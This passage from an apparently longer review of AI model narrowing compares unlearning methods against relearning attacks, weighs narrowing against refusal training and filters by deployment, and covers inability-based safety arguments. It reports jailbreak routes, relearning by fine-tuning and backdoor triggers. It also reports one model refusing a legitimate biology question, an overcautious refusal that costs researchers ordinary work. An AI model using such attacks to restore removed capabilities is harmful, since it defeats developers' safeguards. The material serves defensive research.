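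The method is meant to build several inhibitors. It divides the forget set into parts, say A, B and C. The first stage unlearns A while training the model to keep B and C. The second unlearns A and B while keeping C, and the third unlearns all three. The first stage should create an inhibitor that covers only A, because the model has to suppress A without suppressing the others. An attacker who later retrains the model on C removes the inhibitors that cover C but leaves the first one in place.

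The test used WMDP and Zephyr-7B. An attacker retrained the model on part of the material, using either multiple-choice questions or ordinary text, and the table gives accuracy on the rest.

| Attacker has | Tested on | RMU, questions | Layered RMU, questions | RMU, text | Layered RMU, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | A | 43% | 26% | 50% | 36% |
| B and C | A | 43% | 34% | 54% | 47% |
| A | C | 45% | 50% | 49% | 54% |

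Layering protected A well from an attacker who had only C and multiple-choice questions. Giving the attacker text weakened the protection, and adding B weakened it further. In the other direction, when the attacker retrained on A, layering made the protection worse. Every stage had suppressed A, so retraining on A disturbs every inhibitor. With SimNPO, a variant of NPO, layering gave more modest protection, but it worked in both directions.

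General ability fell only slightly. With RMU, the MMLU score was 57% with or without layering, down from 58%, and layering lowered SimNPO's score by two points. The method takes more computation and needs careful tuning at each stage, and the number of pairs of parts the model must tell apart grows quickly. A developer could put its most dangerous material in A, but an attacker who already had some of that material would then be in the best position to recover the rest.

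Qian and colleagues themselves say that layering adds more suppression. The inhibitors are hypothetical, but the hypothesis fits the one-way results and doesn't require the underlying knowledge to disappear.

### Editing the less prominent directions

Xiao and colleagues investigated why relearning works so quickly. They recorded a Llama-3.1-8B model's activations on the forget set and found the directions along which the activations varied most. A few dominant directions accounted for nearly all of the variation, and many minor ones accounted for the rest. Unlearning mainly changed the dominant directions, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of those changes.

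Their simplified theory predicts that after $T$ steps of relearning, the share of the change reversed along direction $k$ is

$$1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T}$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along that direction and $c$ is a constant. If $c\sigma_k^2$ is 0.1 for a dominant direction, 50 steps reverse 99.3% of the change. For a minor direction with a hundredth of the variance, 50 steps reverse only 4.9%, and reaching 99.3% takes 5,000.

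Minor Component Unlearning therefore removes the dominant directions $v_k$ from the activations $h$ before calculating the unlearning loss:

$$P(h) = h - \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \langle h, v_k \rangle\, v_k$$

The loss then acts mainly on the minor directions. The researchers combined this with two earlier techniques. MLP Breaking trains parts of each layer to produce outputs unrelated to their original ones, much like what circuit breakers do with activations. Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) removes common patterns from each weight update, so that unlearning disturbs what is specific to the forget set.

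| Method | Cybersecurity before and after attack | Biology before and after attack | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6% | 64.0% | 65.1% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% → 55.8% | 29.9% → 58.8% | 61.8%, 58.7% |
| With minor components | 26.0% → 52.0% | 29.1% → 57.5% | 60.4%, 60.3% |
| With CIR | 20.2% → 37.2% | 22.1% → 29.7% | 65.0%, 64.8% |
| With both | 25.9% → 31.6% | 22.8% → 26.4% | 64.7%, 64.5% |

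The two MMLU figures are for the cybersecurity and biology models. With both techniques, the attack recovered little and general ability fell by less than a point, which is much better than any of the LAT results. But most of the improvement comes from CIR, since working on minor components changed little without it.

The choice of directions seems to matter. When Xiao and colleagues removed 32 random directions instead of the dominant ones, the cybersecurity score after the attack was 37.6%, about the same as with CIR alone. However, SAM with CIR did even better on that subject, at 28.5%. The test sets are also small. The held-out fifth of the 144 biology questions is only about 29 questions, so differences of a few points may be noise. The researchers also chose the number of directions partly by how well the model resisted relearning, which favours their method.

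### How close this comes to erasure

The best biology result was 26.4%, close to the score of about 25% that erasure would leave on a held-out test like this one. This is the strongest evidence here that training a finished model can remove knowledge rather than only hide it.

It is still far from proof. The forget set has three short sentences per question, so the biology attack used only about 350 sentences, a tiny amount compared with what EleutherAI used to attack its filtered models. Xiao and colleagues' own formula also describes slow recovery rather than none. They argue separately that an attacker could never reliably restore the minor directions, because these encode details specific to each example and the updates from different examples cancel out. That argument holds only if the attacker lacks the missing facts, and the experiment does not measure how long reteaching them would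 take.

Ghosal and colleagues included a retrained model for comparison, but the experiments on LAT and the three related methods did not, so the safest reading is that all these methods strengthen suppression to varying degrees. Shankar and colleagues consider suppression sufficient for some purposes, such as stopping a model from reciting copyrighted text, but think that defending against hazardous knowledge requires, at a minimum, true forgetting.

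### Attacks that training did not include

LAT has done better against unfamiliar prompts than against relearning. Sheshadri's team added it, together with attacks on word embeddings, to refusal training for Llama-3-8B. An automated jailbreak that rewrites its requests then succeeded 3.3% of the time, compared with 14.3% after refusal training alone. Starting the model's reply with the opening of a harmful answer worked 6.8% of the time, down from 13.5%. Training had included no such prompts. The combined method took nine times as much computation as ordinary refusal training, and the model's MMLU score fell from 63.9% to 61.3%. The researchers still got past the defence with a handwritten question about the history of Molotov cocktails that ended by asking how to make one.

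LAT also removed backdoors whose triggers the developer did not know. The team trained five models that behaved harmfully when a prompt contained a secret phrase, using examples of harmful text but not the phrase itself. On a scale where higher is safer, one model scored −12.9 when its prompt contained the trigger. DPO alone raised this to −8.7, and DPO with LAT raised it to 2.7. Hidden failures of this kind led Casper to propose scoping. The experiment did not test whether fine-tuning would bring the backdoors back.

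LAT does not help reliably. In Casper's experiments with untargeted LAT, some settings made planted trojans harder to remove, as did some runs with ordinary adversarial training or random perturbations. The results depended heavily on the choice of layer, and the researchers found no principled way to set $\epsilon$. A company using LAT would have to search for good settings without knowing which trojans its model had.

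Resistance to one kind of attack can carry over to another. Fan and colleagues found that SAM, which trains only against changes to weights, also stopped an automated jailbreak that weakened NPO alone. But when Che and colleagues compared 11 attacks across 65 unlearned models, the success of fine-tuning on biology papers did not closely track the success of the other attacks. A model could resist prompts and perturbed activations fairly well and still be vulnerable to fine-tuning.

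Fine-tuning also usually recovered more than the best prompt attack did. Che and colleagues therefore suggest using fine-tuning to estimate cautiously what undiscovered prompts might recover. The company should run relearning tests on its Python model even if its customers will only send prompts.

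## When narrowing is preferable to refusal training

Narrowing is most useful when outsiders can change a model's weights. If every user must use the developer's interface, refusal training and external filters usually give most of the protection for much less money. The choice also depends on how fixed the model's job is, whether anyone can list the dangerous skills, how much harm losing a skill would do, and whether the model can look up what it no longer knows.

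| Deployment | Who can change the weights | The job | Can the model look things up? | What fits best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical billing model behind an interface | Only the company | Fixed | No | Output checks and scope rejection, with narrowing as an optional extra |
| Model that customers can fine-tune | Customers, through the provider's service | Different for each customer | Sometimes | Filtering out listed hazards before training, plus monitoring and outside filters |
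| Small model with published weights | Anyone | Broad or narrow | Yes, if a user adds search | Pretraining filtering, or distillation into a fresh student if the job is narrow |
| General agent | Only the developer | Open-ended | Yes | Refusal training, outside filters and limits on tools, with a few named hazards removed |

### One fixed job behind an interface

Suppose a hospital uses a model to turn doctors' notes into billing codes. The job rarely changes, and the hospital has many thousands of past examples, so it could assemble an almost complete retain set, which makes this an unusually good case for passive scoping. But the hospital may not need it, because ordinary software can discard any output that isn't on the official list of codes. That filter would block instructions for making a nerve agent even if the model could still produce them.

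The Python model is harder to contain because it writes free text, and a comment in a program can hold dangerous instructions. Its company should still start with scope rejection and an outside filter, which take little data and are easy to correct. A filter also lets the company see what people are trying to do. In a reply reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives this as one reason for the company's strict biology safeguards, and writes that Anthropic has seen and blocked potential attempts to misuse its models for bioweapons. Without a monitor, a narrowed model would answer such a person badly, but the company would not know that the person had asked.

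The main argument for adding narrowing is that filters can fail without anyone noticing. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers and retroactively worsened its rating for the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. If the model behind the classifiers had really lost the relevant knowledge, the gap would have mattered much less. However, Barez and colleagues warn that combining several safety methods can compound the loss of performance.

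The harm from losing a skill depends partly on whether anyone would notice. If narrowing made the billing model worse at coding a rare disease, an insurer would probably reject the claim and the hospital could fix the model. If the hospital used a model to pick out urgent cases from X-ray reports, the same loss might delay a patient's treatment without anyone noticing. I would be reluctant to narrow this second model, even though its job is just as fixed.

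Many companies rent a general model and cannot edit its weights. Delcourt and colleagues argue that the risk of users pushing such models outside their purpose has held back adoption in law, medicine and finance. They suggest that providers could attach a scope to the access key each application uses. This would restrict the model rather than narrow it, but it would suit a company with one small job and no machine-learning staff.

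### The cost of one model per job

A company with several products could narrow a separate model for each one, or use one general model with safeguards for all of them. Let $N$ be the number of deployments, $b$ the number of times the base model changes in the first year, and $k$ the number of times each deployment's task changes. A simple estimate of the first year's costs is

$$C_{\text{narrow}} = N(1+b+k)\,n$$

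$$C_{\text{general}} = (1+b)\,G + N\left[(1+b+k)\,s + f\right]$$

Here $n$ is the cost of narrowing one model and running relearning tests on it, $G$ is the cost of building and testing safeguards for one base model, $s$ is the cost of fitting those safeguards to one deployment, and $f$ is the yearly cost of running its filters.

The estimate assumes that the company has to narrow again after every change. A new base model has different weights, so the old edits don't carry over. A new task may need a skill that narrowing removed, in which case the company has to start again from the general model.

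All the figures in this example are invented: $n$ is \$60,000, $G$ is \$300,000, $s$ is \$5,000 and $f$ is \$10,000. The table lists the cost of narrowing first and the cost of the general model second, in millions of dollars.

| Changes in the year | 1 deployment | 5 deployments | 20 deployments |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.06 / 0.32 | 0.30 / 0.38 | 1.20 / 0.60 |
| Two new base models, one new task each | 0.24 / 0.93 | 1.20 / 1.05 | 4.80 / 1.50 |
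| Two new base models, a new task every month | 0.90 / 0.99 | 4.50 / 1.33 | 18.00 / 2.60 |

If neither the base model nor the task changes, narrowing is cheaper for up to six deployments. With two new base models and one new task, it is cheaper for up to four, and if the task changes monthly, it is cheaper only for a single deployment. Changing the task reduces narrowing's cost advantage more than changing the base model does, because a new base model would also require the company to rebuild its safeguards.

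The result depends on who pays for the safeguards. If a supplier includes them in the price of its model, $G$ is zero for the company, and in the middle row the general model costs \$30,000 for a single deployment, against \$240,000 for narrowing. But pruning or distillation may produce a smaller model that is cheaper to run. If that saved \$150,000 a year per deployment, narrowing in the middle row would be cheaper for up to 14 deployments and break even at 15. Distilling into a student with random weights could raise $n$ to roughly the cost of pretraining, which few products could justify unless the model is small.

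These costs leave out the harm that either approach prevents. For 20 deployments in the middle row, narrowing costs \$3.3 million more. If one serious misuse would do \$500 million of damage, narrowing would have to cut the yearly chance of it by at least 0.66 percentage points more than the safeguards do to justify the extra cost. A reduction that large is implausible for 20 billing models that return only codes, but much more plausible for models whose weights many people hold.

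### When customers can fine-tune the model

Some providers keep the weights private but let customers train the model on their own data. Tinker, a service from the AI company Thinking Machines, lets users choose the data, the loss function and the training loop. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* places such services between ordinary access and published weights. Customers can do more harm than with prompts alone, but the provider can still monitor them, keep its guardrails in place and withdraw access.

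A provider whose customers include a law firm, a games studio and a vaccine company shouldn't rely on refusal training, because customers who fine-tune a model can weaken its refusals without meaning to. It can't use passive scoping either, because it doesn't know what the next customer will want, and a model narrowed to legal work would be useless to the games studio. But it can list some knowledge that almost no customer needs. Filtering that knowledge out of the training data leaves the least for a customer to revive, and classifiers that run outside the model will keep working after a customer has changed the weights.

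Harmless-looking data can restore a capability, so screening customers' uploads is not enough. The provider should also test the model on the listed hazards both before and after the customer's training.

The vaccine company is harder to serve because it may need the virology that the provider filtered out. The removable modules that Roland and colleagues developed would suit this case if they work in much larger models. Until they do, the provider would need a second model for vetted customers, or one general model with different filters, which is how Anthropic separates Fable from Mythos.

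If a customer's job is fixed, it makes sense to narrow the model last, after fine-tuning it for the job. The fine-tuning can then draw on all the general model's skills, and there is no later training to bring back the ones that narrowing removed. If the customer wants to keep tuning after that, the provider will have to repeat the tests each time.

### Publishing the weights

When the University of Oxford (2025) announced its filtering study with EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute, it noted that many governments worry about the lack of safeguards on openly available models, which nobody can withdraw once they are released. Thinking Machines concluded that a developer cannot rely on refusals as a durable safeguard for these models.

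A start-up that wants to publish a three-billion-parameter model for summarising documents on a phone should filter the pretraining data if it trains the model itself. A summariser doesn't need laboratory methods for growing viruses, so filtering them out would remove little that is useful to it. If the start-up begins with another developer's published model, narrowing that model or distilling a new student from it achieves little, because an attacker can still download the original. The original model's developer is in a much better position to prevent harm than the companies that adapt it.

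The start-up should not expect too much from the filter, though, because reteaching a model this small would take little compute, as it did for the filtered protein models.

Whether filtering can work depends on the hazard. Thinking Machines suspects that much dangerous biology consists of specific findings, such as protocols, reagents and conditions, which a model learns from particular documents and could not work out by general reasoning. A developer can leave those documents out of the training data. Filtering looks less promising for hacking, because a model that is good at finding and fixing bugs already has many of the skills hacking requires. Thinking Machines treats filtering as an open question, partly because a capable model might derive what the filter removed.

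### What developers have done before releasing weights

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI filtered the pretraining data for safety and, separately, tried to find out how dangerous the model could become if misused. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* reports that researchers fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they used reinforcement learning on tasks related to creating biological threats and let the model browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it to solve hacking challenges. The resulting models did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the "High" level for biological risk in the company's framework.

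Browsing is an important part of that test because an attacker would certainly use a search engine to fill any gaps left by filtering. The filter's contribution to the result is unknown. EleutherAI complained in 2025 that developers who report safety filtering, including OpenAI, don't describe their methods, say how much data they remove, or measure how filtering affects a model's abilities. Without a comparison model trained on unfiltered data, gpt-oss is evidence that a large developer thought removal was worth doing, but not that it worked.

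Thinking Machines relied on testing when it released two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. It ran its own tests, had four outside organisations look for problems, and fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests. These versions gave no new help with weapons or hacking beyond what other open-weight models give. The company concluded that publishing the weights was unlikely to add material risk. It describes removing capabilities through data curation or later training as research it wants to pursue, and does not claim to have removed any from these models.

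This way of justifying a release has a weakness that builds up over time. Every release raises the level of the available models, which the next developer uses as its standard. If ten developers in turn each published a model 5% more capable than the last, and each called the difference immaterial, the tenth model would be 63% more capable than the original standard. Thinking Machines partly anticipates this. It calls a finding that a model does not advance the frontier "important but not sufficient", and it also considered whether features such as image and audio input would make harmful abilities easier to use. It expects its approach to change as its models get closer to the frontier. A developer that had erased a capability could justify a release without relying on what others had published.

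Removal seems to matter more when developers release specialised biological models. These are usually smaller than leading language models, and their developers typically publish the weights. *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, notes that developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify releasing weights, but warns that filtering may not withstand fine-tuning. A developer who wants to use this justification should therefore publish how much fine-tuning it takes to reverse the filtering, along with the test scores.

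Filtering is also an option for closed models, such as Anthropic's. The company has tested filtering out information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and says it did so because such material is difficult to unlearn later.

### General agents with search and tools

A general agent might book travel, repair a database and summarise medical papers, so passive scoping would remove very little from it. The agent could also look up much of what a filter had left out, which is why EleutherAI concluded that filtering has to be one defence among several.

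For an agent like this, the developer should rely mainly on refusal training, filters on requests and outputs, and control over tools. An agent that books travel doesn't need permission to run arbitrary code, and withholding that permission is simpler and more certain than trying to remove its ability to program. Filtering out a few kinds of specialist knowledge is still worthwhile if it barely affects the agent's performance, since the agent would then have to search for that knowledge, and its searches would at least leave a record.

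Refusals also cause collateral losses, which can be large when legitimate work is close to the hazard. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) describes a September 2026 test in which a researcher asked six models how the plant-derived detergent saponin helps to break open human cells in patient samples, which makes microbial DNA easier to find. The models worked as agents with tools for searching and reading papers. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, while Claude Opus 5 and four leading open-weight models answered. A molecular biologist who knows the subject graded the answers and gave the best open-weight ones 85% and Opus 5 75%.

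This was one question and one grader, but it shows a real problem for a diagnostics laboratory. The refusal stopped ordinary work, and anyone with bad intentions could have got the answer from another model for about five cents. A better filter or verified access would have solved the laboratory's problem, but narrowing would not, because the laboratory needed that knowledge for its work.

The case for narrowing is stronger if the developer can divide an agent's work. The developer could give routine parts, such as sorting messages or extracting dates, to small narrowed models and use a general model only for planning. A model with dangerous skills would then do less of the work, although the planner would still have those skills.

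### Safety arguments from inability

Successful narrowing also lets a developer make a safety argument from inability, which is that the model cannot cause a certain harm because it lacks the skill, whatever its motives and whatever anyone asks it to do. This argument doesn't require evidence about the model's motives, which are hard to observe, or a monitor that catches every bad action.

Safety arguments for the most capable models have also relied on inability. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that misalignment poses a low risk. Its first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and further claims cover the models' alignment and the company's safeguards. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's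 Risk Report*. Their best guess in October was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly light, since they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report.

Safety arguments relied heavily on a model's inability to cause harm because evaluators can give a model a hard task and watch it fail, but they have no comparable test of whether it would behave well in a situation nobody has tried. Also, if the model can't do the damage, a mistake about its motives matters much less.

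But the argument stops holding when the model improves, and evaluators may not be able to tell when that happens. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations, and METR could not use the tasks to put an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The same month, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that these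 capabilities were also becoming harder to measure.

An argument made for one model can't be assumed to hold for the next. Anthropic's February report argued that the risk of automated research was very low, but only for Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models. METR, in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, did not think the report adequately supported even that conclusion. Anthropic's August report lists among its limitations the possibility that relevant capabilities change suddenly with scale.

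Narrowing could keep an inability argument valid for longer for a chosen skill. A developer could remove a model's knowledge of virology and measure how hard it was to restore, instead of relying on the next model happening to be bad at virology. The developer would still have to renew the argument for each new base model, because a stronger one might work out the removed knowledge or make better use of a textbook in its context.

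Suppression lowers a model's score on a capability test while leaving the capability in place. A developer that suppressed virology and then cited the low score as evidence of inability would mislead itself, and perhaps its evaluators. Any inability argument that rests on narrowing therefore needs relearning tests, even if the model will stay behind an interface.

Narrowing doesn't help when the deployment needs the dangerous skill. A model that Anthropic uses to speed up AI research has to be good at AI research, whatever the retain set. But a billing model or a Python assistant doesn't need to know how to train a language model or how its own monitors work. If most deployed copies were models like these, developers would have to make difficult arguments about motives and monitoring for far fewer systems.
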